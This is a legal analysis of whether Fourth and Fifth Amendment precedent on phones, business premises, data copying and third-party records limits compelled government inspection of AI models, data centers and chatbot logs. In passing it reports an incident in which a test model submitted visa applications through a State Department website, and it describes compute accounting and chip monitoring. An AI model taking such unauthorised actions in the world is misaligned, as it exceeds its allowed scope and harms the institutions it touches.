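# Device search law as precedent for compelled inspection of AI models

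## What an AI inspection demands and which law governs it

In a compelled inspection of an AI model, the government examines the model, its data or its hardware, and the developer cannot legally refuse. Members of the US Congress have drafted several bills that would create this power, but no court has yet ruled on its limits. Lawyers trying to predict those limits therefore rely on rulings about other things that hold information, such as phones, laptops, company servers, business premises and encryption keys. Most of these rulings apply the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, or its Fifth, which bars the government from forcing people to incriminate themselves and from taking property without payment.

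How well a ruling about a phone applies to an AI model depends a lot on what the inspectors want and how they obtain it.

### What inspectors may want

The most valuable item is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. Anyone with a copy can run the model. Inspectors may also want the training data, which is the text, images and other material the weights were learned from, and the code that trained the model or runs it. They may also want user logs, which record what people typed to a company's model and what it answered, and hardware records, which show what chips the company uses, where they are and what computations they performed.

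The purpose of the inspection determines which of these materials matter. An inspector who suspects that a model can help build a pathogen has to test the model itself. One investigating an incident would naturally start with the user logs, and one enforcing a limit on the size of training runs needs hardware records. The materials also involve different people. Weights are the developer's own product, user logs contain customers' words, and a cloud company that rents out the chips may hold the hardware records.

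### Four levels of access

In the least intrusive form of inspection, inspectors send the model prompts and read its answers, while the weights stay where they are. The weakness of this method is that inspectors have to trust the developer to connect them to the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study of how states could check each other's compliance with AI treaties, identifies this as one of the main difficulties of testing somebody else's model.

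A second level is review on the developer's premises. Inspectors read code and training data on machines that the developer controls, run tests directly on the weights, and leave with their notes and results. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed area of a chip that could make this safer for both sides, because it runs only code that both have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. They doubt that existing chips would withstand a hostile state trying to break the seal. The problem is milder for a domestic regulator dealing with an American company.

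Inspectors can also take a copy of the weights, and the developer then has no practical control over what happens to it. The department holding the copy can run the model as often as it likes, study its internal workings or retrain it without its safeguards, and so can anyone who steals the file from the department. The older law on seizing objects fits copying awkwardly because the developer still has the original.

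Inspectors can also enter a data center or monitor it from a distance. They might count chips, install cameras or collect records of chip use. Scher and Thiergart explain a method called compute accounting, in which the data center keeps a register of what its chips did and a verifier checks it, for instance by re-running some of the declared work. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, has 72 million chip-hours available in thirty days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 28 million of them, assuming the chips run at full speed. If inspectors have verified more than about 44 million chip-hours, too few remain for a run of that size, so they can rule one out for that month.

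These levels are not strictly ordered by intrusiveness. Inspectors can enter a building to count chips without seeing anything a model has learned, while a developer can send them a complete copy of a model's weights without anyone entering a building. The levels can also substitute for one another. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection can often replace unfinished technical methods, so a regulator with poor tools has a reason to ask for more access.

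### S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The clearest American example of a demand for copies is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems for risks such as loss of human control and use as weapons. It covers systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the 100,000 chips in the example above would pass in under twelve days. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

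Every covered developer would have to take part in the program and give the Secretary, on request, the "materials and information necessary" to run it. The bill lists what these may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- its weights or other adjustable parameters
- the interface engine or other implementation of the system
- detailed information about its training, its architecture and other aspects

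The list only illustrates what the Secretary "may" request, so one could argue that the general phrase also covers user logs and hardware records. A developer that failed to comply could not deploy the system, meaning release, sell or otherwise provide access to it outside its own custody. The fine of at least $1 million per day of violation applies to refusing a request as well as to unlawful deployment, so a developer that kept its model in-house would still face the fine for refusing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

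It is unclear how early the duty begins. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, supports the bill but regrets that it requires disclosure before deployment and not before training or internal use. That is the correct deadline, but the bill's definition of a covered developer includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the Secretary can request materials before deployment. A department could plausibly read the bill as allowing requests much earlier, although the bill weakens that reading by defining an advanced system by the computing power already spent on training it.

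The text's omissions matter at least as much for constitutional purposes. It has no requirement that a judge review a request before fines start, no rules on how the department must guard a copy or when it must delete it, and no payment to the developer. It also doesn't expressly authorize anyone to enter a data center. Its only provision on hardware requires the Secretary to outline proposals for continuous monitoring in a later plan for Congress.

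### Federal law in force in December 2026

S. 2938 is still a bill and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. As of December 6, 2026, no federal statute written for AI compels a developer to give inspectors its weights, its training data or entry to its data centers.

The White House has relied on agreements with AI companies, starting with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which provides only for voluntary access (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In September it announced another order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). President Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force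 starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In early December its six signatories promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

Officials came closest to speaking of compulsion on October 9, just after Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had submitted visa applications through a State Department website. The leaders of the White House's AI task force responded that notifying the government of such incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) observed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the response left any penalties unclear. The response also concerned incident reports, and a duty to report an incident does not give anyone the right to inspect the model.

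Older, general investigative powers apply to AI companies as they do to any business. A grand jury investigating a crime can subpoena a developer's records, and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company it is investigating. Neither power creates a standing program of model inspection. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply, might provide a basis for one. The Biden administration relied on it in 2023 to require reports on large training runs, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The act's section on gathering information mentions inspection of premises and property, but Congress has renewed the act for limited periods, and no court has decided whether that section could support a demand for model weights.

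California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

Congress has stronger AI proposals to consider than it did a year ago. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) singles out the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them, although most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The rival MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave testing to private auditors. In the Senate, the two lawmakers leading bipartisan talks on AI safety said in late September that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety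 talks stall out in Senate*).

### A hypothetical order

Suppose that Congress has passed a statute somewhat broader than S. 2938, and that a federal department uses it to send an order to an AI developer. The department suspects no crime, no judge has seen the order, and each day of refusal brings a fine. The department demands:

1. a copy of the weights of a model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights
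2. review of the model's training data
3. entry to the data center where the developer runs the model, which it leases from another company

At two bytes per parameter, the copy is 2 terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in under half an hour.

The training data would be too large for inspectors to read in full. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. By that rule, a model of this size that only just reached 10²⁶ operations would have trained on about 17 trillion tokens, or more than 12 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need some 95,000 years. Inspectors would therefore "review" the data with search software and samples, and the choice of search terms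 would largely determine what they saw.

Entry to the data center involves a party other than the developer. The building's owner has its own rights in it, and other tenants may keep machines in the same halls.

### The constitutional vocabulary

The Fourth Amendment protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures". The government conducts a search when it intrudes on property, or on a reasonable expectation of privacy, to obtain information. It seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of it, and lawyers dispute whether copying data counts as a seizure. Companies can invoke the amendment too, though courts give a business less protection than a home.

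A warrant is a judge's permission, given in advance, to search or seize. To get one, an officer must swear to facts that show probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe exactly what the officer may search and seize, a rule called particularity. An officer with a warrant does not need the owner's cooperation. The department in the hypothetical suspects no crime, so it could not get an ordinary criminal warrant.

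A subpoena is a written order to testify or to produce documents. The standard is lower than for a warrant because recipients search their own files and can first ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand. Broadly, the demand must serve a lawful purpose, seek relevant material and not impose an unreasonable burden. Many agencies can issue subpoenas themselves, but if the recipient refuses, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce them. The demand for the weights looks much like a subpoena without that court enforcement step. Entry to the data center looks more like an administrative inspection, which checks whether a business complies with regulations and doesn't require suspicion of a crime.

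Two clauses of the Fifth Amendment are also relevant. The self-incrimination clause bars the government from forcing a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. It covers testimony, including what an act such as handing over a file can imply, but generally not the contents of documents that someone wrote voluntarily beforehand. A company cannot claim this protection, so the clause matters mainly for individuals, such as an engineer whom inspectors order to reveal a password.

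The takings clause allows the government to take private property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation". A developer's successful Fourth Amendment challenge can stop an inspection before it starts, whereas a successful takings claim usually leads only to payment, after the department already has the weights.

### How courts reason from older cases

When no earlier ruling covers the facts, an American court reasons by analogy. It looks for decisions on similar facts, works out which facts led to the result, and asks whether the new case shares them. The Supreme Court's decisions on constitutional questions bind every other American court. A federal appeals court's decisions bind only the lower federal courts in its region. American courts may find a European ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

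The department's lawyers would compare a demand for the weights to a demand for the records that a regulated factory has to show its inspectors. The developer's lawyers would compare the weights to a suspect's hard drive, which police normally need a warrant to search. Both comparisons are partly accurate, since the weights are a company's product and also a very large digital file. A court would have to choose between them by looking at why each older rule exists. If judges protect phones because a phone can expose nearly all of its owner's private life, the rule applies to a model only to the extent that the model exposes somebody's private life. A rule meant to keep officials from arbitrarily singling out businesses would apply to the data center regardless of what its machines contained.

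## Whether inspecting a model is a search

The Fourth Amendment limits an inspection only if it involves a search or a seizure. Otherwise, the amendment doesn't require inspectors to have a warrant, or even a reason. A search or seizure has to be reasonable, and courts have separate rules for what is reasonable when the target is a regulated business.

Courts test for intrusions on privacy and on property separately, and an act that meets either test is a search. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains both tests and discusses AI-assisted surveillance and police access to chatbot histories, neither of which involves the government examining a company's model.

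### The privacy test and the property test

The privacy test for a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). According to the National Constitution Center's summary, federal agents suspected Charles Katz of phoning gambling information to clients in other states, and they attached a listening device to the outside of the public phone booth he used. The government stressed that the booth was partly glass, so anyone could see him. The Court still found a search, because Katz had closed the door to shut out "the uninvited ear". Under the test courts now use, which comes from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, a person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable. What a person "knowingly exposes to the public" is not protected.

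A developer that posts its weights for anybody to download doesn't expect privacy in them, and an inspector can download them too. A developer that keeps its weights on guarded servers and lets only a few employees access them clearly does, but the harder question is whether society accepts a company's expectation of privacy in an industrial product.

Under the property test, officials conduct a search when they intrude on something the Fourth Amendment lists, such as a person's papers or effects, to obtain information. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents without a valid warrant attached a GPS tracker to the underside of a Jeep and tracked it for 28 days. The government argued that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in the underside of a car or in its movements on public roads. The Supreme Court found a search without deciding that question, because a car is an effect and the agents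 had physically intruded on it to learn where it went.

The trespass test clearly covers an inspector who plugs a drive into a developer's server. An order to send the weights over a network is a harder case because no official touches the server. The majority in *Jones* said that the privacy test still governs cases involving electronic signals without a trespass. Justice Alito, who wanted to decide the case on privacy alone, replied that the boundary is unclear because some courts have treated unwanted electronic contact with a computer as a trespass.

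A developer might avoid this difficulty by arguing that the weights are themselves an effect. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court majority applied the privacy test to phone location records. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that judges should first ask whether data are someone's papers or effects. He cited historical evidence that "effects" included commercial goods, and state laws that treat computer data as property. Weights would fit his approach well, since the developer can use, alter and delete them and keep everyone else out. They would not have to be a form of speech to qualify, which helps developers because Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. But no other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion, so a developer would be unwise to rely on it alone.

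### What the Court decided about phones

The developer's lawyers would probably first cite *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court decided two cases together. In California, police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, found two handguns under the hood of his car and arrested him. An officer looked through his smartphone, and a detective searched it again about two hours later. Photographs and videos from the phone helped to convict Riley over an earlier shooting. In Massachusetts, officers arrested Brima Wurie after an apparent drug sale, opened his flip phone, found the number labeled "my house" and traced it to an apartment that contained drugs and a gun. The police did not have a warrant to search either phone.

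The police relied on an old exception that lets officers search people they arrest. In an earlier case, the Court had allowed an officer to open a crumpled cigarette packet from an arrested man's pocket. The federal government argued that looking through a phone was "materially indistinguishable" from looking through physical items like the packet or a wallet. Chief Justice Roberts replied that one might as well equate riding a horse with flying to the moon.

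He began with the reasons for the exception: protecting officers and stopping suspects from destroying evidence. Data can't injure an officer. Police can usually prevent a remote wipe by switching the phone off or putting it in a cheap foil bag that blocks radio waves.

The intrusion on privacy was far greater than with a wallet. The best-selling smartphone of the time held 16 gigabytes, enough for millions of pages of text, while nobody carries years of mail in a pocket. A phone also holds many kinds of record, and an address, a prescription, a bank statement and a video reveal more together than any does alone. Much of this data is intimate, such as the searches about symptoms of disease, minute-by-minute location histories, and apps for addiction and pregnancy that Roberts mentioned. Some of the data might not be on the phone. He wrote that using a phone to read files on a distant server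 would be like finding a key in a suspect's pocket and claiming the right to search the house.

In *Riley*, all nine justices agreed that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. But they did not decide what counts as a search. The governments involved had accepted that the officers searched the phones, and the Court noted in a footnote that the cases did not raise the question whether inspecting aggregated digital information is a search in other circumstances. So even if a model were exactly like a phone, *Riley* would mainly help a court decide how much protection the model should get after the court had found that inspecting it was a search.

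### How far a model is like a phone

A reviewer of law professor Orin Kerr's book *The Digital Fourth Amendment* observed in Lawfare that analogies guide courts less the further a technology is from traditional settings. An AI model is much further than a phone is from a traditional setting such as the search of a pocket.

Storage capacity mattered to the Court in *Riley* because people fill their phones with records of their lives. At 2 terabytes, the weights in the hypothetical order would fill 125 of the 16-gigabyte phones in that case, but inspectors can't read a weight file directly, as they could a mailbox. They learn from it by running the model or by studying how its parts respond to different inputs.

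The premise about variety is weaker for a model. A phone brings together many kinds of information about its owner, but a model's weights derive from text by a very large number of people, and very little of that text concerns the developer. A model can sometimes repeat personal details from its training data, but this affects the privacy of the people described rather than the developer's.

Unlike searching a person's phone, inspecting a company's model doesn't reveal intimate facts about its owner. Experts who studied the weights could learn the model's design, its abilities and perhaps something about how the developer trained it. Competitors would pay a lot for this information, but it isn't what the Court meant when it wrote that phones hold "the privacies of life", because a company has no medical history or love life.

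The government's need is different too. In *Riley*, Roberts wrote that data on a phone, once officers had secured it, "can endanger no one". The department in the hypothetical wants the weights because it fears that the model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Since courts weigh the intrusion against the government's need, a judge who took that danger seriously would have a reason to allow more than that case did.

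The Court's suspicion of stretching old rules to cover digital files does carry over. California had proposed that police could look at any data with a paper equivalent. The Court refused, because permission to look at a snapshot in a wallet doesn't justify looking at thousands of photographs. If the department cited rules on inspecting factory ledgers, a developer could reply that a copied model, unlike a copied ledger, can do the company's work for whoever has the copy. If the department promised to handle the copy carefully, the developer could quote Roberts. When the government offered to write rules for agents who came across remotely stored data, he called them "[p]robably a good idea" but no substitute for constitutional protection.

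A statute might make some judges less strict. Justice Alito agreed with the result in *Riley* but said he would reconsider the question if legislatures drew reasonable distinctions between categories of information. S. 2938 wouldn't be a good example, because it lists code, data and weights together and treats them alike.

### What a company may keep private

Developers have a better argument in cases about business premises, where nothing intimate was at stake. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a fire inspector without a warrant wanted to enter Norman See's locked warehouse during a routine check of the city's buildings. See refused, and the city prosecuted him. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a businessman, like someone at home, has "a constitutional right to go about his business free from unreasonable official entries".

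The Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) shows where that protection stops. Dow ran a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan, with much of its equipment in the open between buildings, and spent at least $3.25 million a year on security. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected two power plants there with Dow's consent, but Dow refused a second inspection. Instead of seeking a warrant, the agency hired a commercial photographer, who took about 75 pictures from as low as 1,200 feet. When magnified, the pictures showed power lines half an inch thick.

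The justices held, five to four, that this was not a search. The majority reasoned that anyone with an airplane and a mapping camera could have taken the same pictures, and that the open parts of a plant are more like a field than like the yard of a house. It also said that Dow "plainly" had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings, and that a device able to penetrate walls and record discussions of chemical formulae would raise far more serious questions.

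Secret weights resemble the formulae much more than the pipes, because the developer keeps them hidden indoors, where no member of the public can see them. This is the best reason to think that a court would accept a developer's expectation of privacy as reasonable, and it doesn't depend on treating a model as a personal record like a diary.

The same ruling limits what the developer gains. Dow had argued that trade secret law barred competitors from photographing the plant, but the Court answered that trade secret law does not define the reach of the Fourth Amendment. The agency wanted the pictures "to regulate, not to compete with, Dow". A developer therefore can't win just by proving that its weights are a trade secret. The Court also repeated that owners of commercial property, unlike homeowners, can't expect to be free of all inspections.

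### Prompting a model and testing it

When a company offers its model to anyone who opens an account, a government employee who opens one and asks the model questions is almost certainly not conducting a search. The opinion in *Dow Chemical* quotes an earlier ruling that "What is observable by the public is observable without a warrant". In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Court likewise found neither a search nor a seizure when an undercover detective walked into a bookstore and bought two magazines. A department could send a million prompts by computer and learn far more than an ordinary customer would, but the mapping camera in *Dow Chemical* also captured far more than an airplane passenger would see, and the Court found no search there. If the terms of service forbade testing, the developer might have a contract claim but probably not a constitutional one.

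Under the privacy test, an inspection probably becomes a search if the department demands access to an unreleased model, or to a version of a public model without its safeguards, even if the inspectors never see the weights. The public can't observe either kind of model, and the model's answers would reveal what the developer had built and chosen to withhold.

Inspecting a model is most clearly a search when inspectors run tests directly on private weights at the developer's offices. They have entered private commercial premises and used the company's property to obtain information, which satisfies both legal tests for a search. The extent of the search is less clear. *Searches and Seizures In A Digital World*, a 2005 article by Kerr, proposes that a search of data occurs when a monitor or other output device exposes it, and covers only the exposed data. Under that theory, an inspector who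 runs 500 questions about pathogens has searched the answers but not the rest of the model.

The department could go further and argue that a test is not a search if it runs inside a sealed system and shows only whether the model passed. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), a federal agent tested white powder from a damaged package, and the Court held that a test showing only whether a substance is cocaine is not a search. That reasoning depended on cocaine being illegal to possess, which meant the test could reveal no legitimate secret. A model that fails a safety test is generally legal to possess, so the comparison would not hold unless Congress changed the law. A court might still consider a pass-or-fail test a very mild search.

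### Copying the weights

*Jacobsen* also established that a seizure requires meaningful interference with possession. Courts have disagreed about whether copying data counts as such interference.

The argument that copying is not a seizure begins with *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), in which a police officer in an apartment wrote down the serial numbers of some expensive stereo equipment. The Supreme Court held that moving the equipment to find the numbers was a search, but that writing them down was not a seizure because it didn't interfere with anyone's possession of the stereo. A federal court in Seattle applied the same idea to computers in *United States v. Gorshkov* (2001), after FBI agents had downloaded files from machines in Russia. The court found no seizure because the owner still had the files and could still use them. In a 2005 article, Kerr also argued that copying is not a seizure,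 but insisted that officials should face the same rules when searching a copy as when searching the original.

Kerr later changed his mind. In *Fourth Amendment Seizures of Computer Data* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2010), he asked readers to imagine that police take a suspect's computer, copy everything on it, return it, and keep the copy without opening it. If only looking is a search and copying is not a seizure, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict making or keeping that copy. His new position, stated in the abstract, was that copying seizes data when it happens without human observation and interrupts the course of the data's possession or transmission. This is consistent with *Hicks*, because the officer who wrote down serial numbers was recording what he had already seen, whereas a machine copy preserves information that no official has yet looked at.

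The strongest ruling for that side came from a state court. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Denver police investigating a fatal arson obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify accounts that had searched for the house's address. The Colorado Supreme Court found that Gavin Seymour had a possessory interest in his search history under the Fourth Amendment, and that copying it "meaningfully interfered with his possessory interest in that data" (quoted in Reason, 2023). A post on The Volokh Conspiracy noted that this was unusual because the court found a Fourth Amendment seizure without first finding that access to the data was a search. Seymour still lost, because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. The decision doesn't bind federal courts, though Gorsuch cited it in *Chatrie* as evidence that the law treats data as property.

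An Oregon theft case is closer to the copying of model weights. CYB3RCRIM3's *4th amendment and copying data* (2006), a law blog post, describes a defendant who copied a file of Intel's passwords and argued that he had deprived the company of nothing, since it still had the file. The court found a theft because Intel had lost exclusive possession and use of its passwords. The post describes the court as having "finessed" the argument, but exclusivity gives secret weights most of their value. A developer whose weights are on someone else's server has lost control over who runs the model, whereas a suspect can still enjoy holiday photographs that the police have copied.

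The department would answer that a theft statute doesn't settle a constitutional question, and that a regulator doesn't compete with the developer, which loses no customers while the copy stays secure. The damage would come from a leak, which may never happen, and the majority in *Dow Chemical* stressed that courts should judge actual invasions of privacy, not potential ones. But that remark concerned searches, and any loss of exclusive possession happens when the weights are copied.

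The developer seems to have the better argument that copying weights is a seizure, even if copying an ordinary document is a closer question. Often the outcome won't depend on this, because inspectors who run their copy are probably conducting a search anyway. But Congress could require developers to deposit their weights with a department that promised not to open the file except in an emergency. Until the department opened the file, there might be no search, and the developer's Fourth Amendment claim would depend on whether copying is a seizure. It shouldn't matter that the developer's own engineers made the copy, since courts treat a private party acting on the government's orders as the government's instrument.

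### Entering and monitoring a data center

Inspectors who enter a data center to count chips are conducting a search, however little they learn about the models running there. The Fourth Amendment protects the premises under *See*, and counting chips is a way of obtaining information. Installing cameras inside would be a physical intrusion of the kind the Court held to be a search in *Jones*.

The law restricts observation from outside much less. After *Dow Chemical*, inspectors can photograph a data center's cooling equipment and power lines from the air without a warrant. The Court suggested that the rule might be different for sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellites. Companies now sell detailed satellite images to anyone who pays, so that exception has probably shrunk. The four dissenters warned that if protection depends on the method of surveillance,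 it will weaken as technology advances. It is less certain whether inspectors can measure a data center's heat without a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that pointing a thermal imager at a house was a search, but it relied heavily on the special privacy of the home, and a data center's heat reveals something about its workload but nothing about anyone's domestic life.

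Monitoring built into the chips would be the hardest case for the law. In *Jones*, Justice Alito imagined that the government had required carmakers to put a tracker in every car. The property test would then offer the driver no protection, because no agent would need to attach anything to the car. A law requiring chipmakers to install hardware that reports how much computing each chip has done would work much the same way. The data center's operator would have to rely on the privacy test and persuade a court that the amount of computing inside a closed building is as private as what someone could see by going in.

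## Personal information in training data and user logs

Inspecting an AI model can expose private information about people other than the developer. User logs hold whatever customers typed, including symptoms, legal problems and drafts of personal letters. Training data hold text by and about a much larger group, many of whom have never used the model. The two groups overlap, because some developers train new models on customers' conversations unless the customer opts out.

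The developer holds this information, and for decades that defeated most Fourth Amendment claims by the people it describes. Under the third-party doctrine, people lost protection for information they gave to someone else. The Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine twice since 2018, and the legal status of user logs now depends mostly on how far the second decision, *Chatrie v. United States*, extends.

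### The third-party doctrine before 2026

The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases in the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey still obtained Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a telephone company record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialed. The Court applied the same reasoning and found it irrelevant that automatic equipment, rather than a human operator, had connected the calls.

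Taken literally, this would leave almost everything people store online unprotected. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of store robberies obtained phone company records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It distinguished them from bank records because they are far more revealing, since a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices. It also reasoned that people don't share these records in any normal sense, because phones generate them automatically and it is hard to live without a phone.

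*Carpenter* also held that an order to hand over documents can be a search. The dissenters had argued that it never is, because the recipient finds and delivers the documents itself. The holding is useful to AI developers because a demand for user logs would probably take the form of such an order.

### What the Court decided in *Chatrie*

On May 20, 2019, an armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security cameras showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police couldn't identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company, in this case Google, to find the phones that were near a certain place at a certain time. Google's Location History service logged a user's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and more than 500 million people had turned it on.

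Google first gave police an hour of data, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union. It then provided two hours of data on nine of them, including where they had gone outside that radius. Finally, it named three people, including Okello Chatrie. Justice Jackson pointed out that the officers had asked for the additional data on all 19 and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

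On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police had conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch reached the same result through his property approach. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that even a short record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the amount of information the government obtains has never determined whether it conducted a search.

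The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the service on, which it estimated only about a third of Google's account holders had done. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly urged people to enable it and didn't tell them how often it would record their position. More importantly, she thought the argument misunderstood smartphones, because sending an email or saving a photo also requires choosing to use a service, and people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

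Justice Alito, whose dissent Justices Thomas and Barrett joined in part, thought *Miller* decided the case. Google, like a bank, used its customers' information for its own business, and it told them that it might share their location with the police. The data covered two hours around a public place, and most account holders did not use the service. He also complained that the ruling would do nothing for Chatrie, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. Barrett wrote in a short separate dissent that she did not dispute *Carpenter* but considered Chatrie's disclosure voluntary.

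The majority left it to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, which depends on whether each of its three steps had probable cause and a sufficiently particular description. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether anyone can write a valid geofence warrant. That uncertainty matters for user logs because an inspector looking for dangerous uses of a model would also search many innocent people's records to find a few relevant ones.

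### Whether the reasoning reaches chatbot conversations

The Congressional Research Service reviewed the law in May 2026 and found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. *Chatrie* didn't resolve the question, but Kagan compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. The ACLU of Massachusetts welcomed the passage but cautioned that it is dicta, remarks that weren't necessary to the decision and so don't bind other courts.

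A chat history fits the comparison well, since its owner can usually reread, continue and delete it. It can also reveal more than a location record, which might show that somebody visited a clinic but not the diagnosis. TeachPrivacy (2026), privacy scholar Daniel Solove's blog, finds three situations in *Chatrie* where the third-party doctrine may no longer apply: when data form an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, when daily life requires sharing them, and when people view them as their own. Heavy chatbot users could make a decent case on all three, although the second is the weakest because many people still don't use one.

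The best argument against protection is that someone who asks a chatbot for advice wants the company's system to use the question. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as depending on whether the data are highly sensitive and whether the person shared them because they wanted the company to control and use them. The company is also the other party to the exchange, much as the bank was in *Miller*, and *Smith* suggests that it makes no difference if a machine receives the question instead of a person.

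But Location History users also wanted Google's computers to process their data, since the service gave them commute updates and recommendations based on their movements, and Chatrie still kept his protection. Chatbot users want an answer, but that doesn't mean they want employees to read the conversation or the company to keep it for years.

The department could also point out that prompts resemble search queries more than locations. Alito wrote that a person's Google search history falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine". State courts have disagreed about this. The Colorado ruling in *Seymour* favored the user, but in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon explains in a comparison with *Chatrie*. *Kurtz* predates Kagan's opinion, so other courts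 may now give it less weight.

In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. According to *Federal Court Rules AI Chatbot Communications Not Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege*, Judge Jed Rakoff reasoned partly that the defendant had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality because the terms of service allowed the company to collect the conversations and perhaps disclose them. But the ruling concerned privilege, which is easier to lose than Fourth Amendment protection. The majority in *Chatrie* found a search even though Google's terms had similar warnings.

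The users seem to have the better argument about the content of conversations in a personal account, but billing details are much closer to the records in *Miller*. Even if users won on both, a safety department wouldn't necessarily need a warrant. Kagan described the warrant requirement as the general rule for officials looking for evidence of a crime, and a department checking a model's safety would say it wasn't doing that.

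Removing names from the logs probably wouldn't take the demand outside the Fourth Amendment either. Google's first two batches of data in *Chatrie* had no names attached, and the majority did not suggest that this kept the demand from being a search. Removing names would still make the intrusion smaller, which would help the department show that the search was reasonable.

### How the government obtains chat records now

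Police and federal agents already ask AI companies for users' conversations. In September 2025, federal authorities obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to help identify a suspect in a child exploitation investigation. They knew only his online username, but he had told an undercover investigator about some harmless exchanges with ChatGPT, including one in which he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant identified him by that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's response. It required OpenAI to disclose his name, account credentials, internet addresses and session histories for April 2025.

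The warrant relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that limits when communications companies may disclose customers' messages and sets out the legal process the government must use to obtain them. Congress wrote it partly because the third-party doctrine might have left electronic messages without constitutional protection. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that the act covers both prompts and a model's responses as the "contents" of communications, so investigators need a warrant to get them. For more than twenty years, courts have treated what people send to a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer receives it.

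The government seems to agree, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent who applied for the OpenAI warrant may simply have copied the wording from a form for email. The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts from xAI. OpenAI's policy is to release users' content to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent", while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

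This could be a serious obstacle for the department in the hypothetical, which couldn't get the criminal warrant that Pfefferkorn thinks the act requires. S. 2938 doesn't mention the act, and a developer could argue that a general duty to provide "materials and information" doesn't override a specific privacy law. Congress could solve this statutory problem by writing an exception for safety inspections, but that wouldn't remove whatever protection users have under the Constitution.

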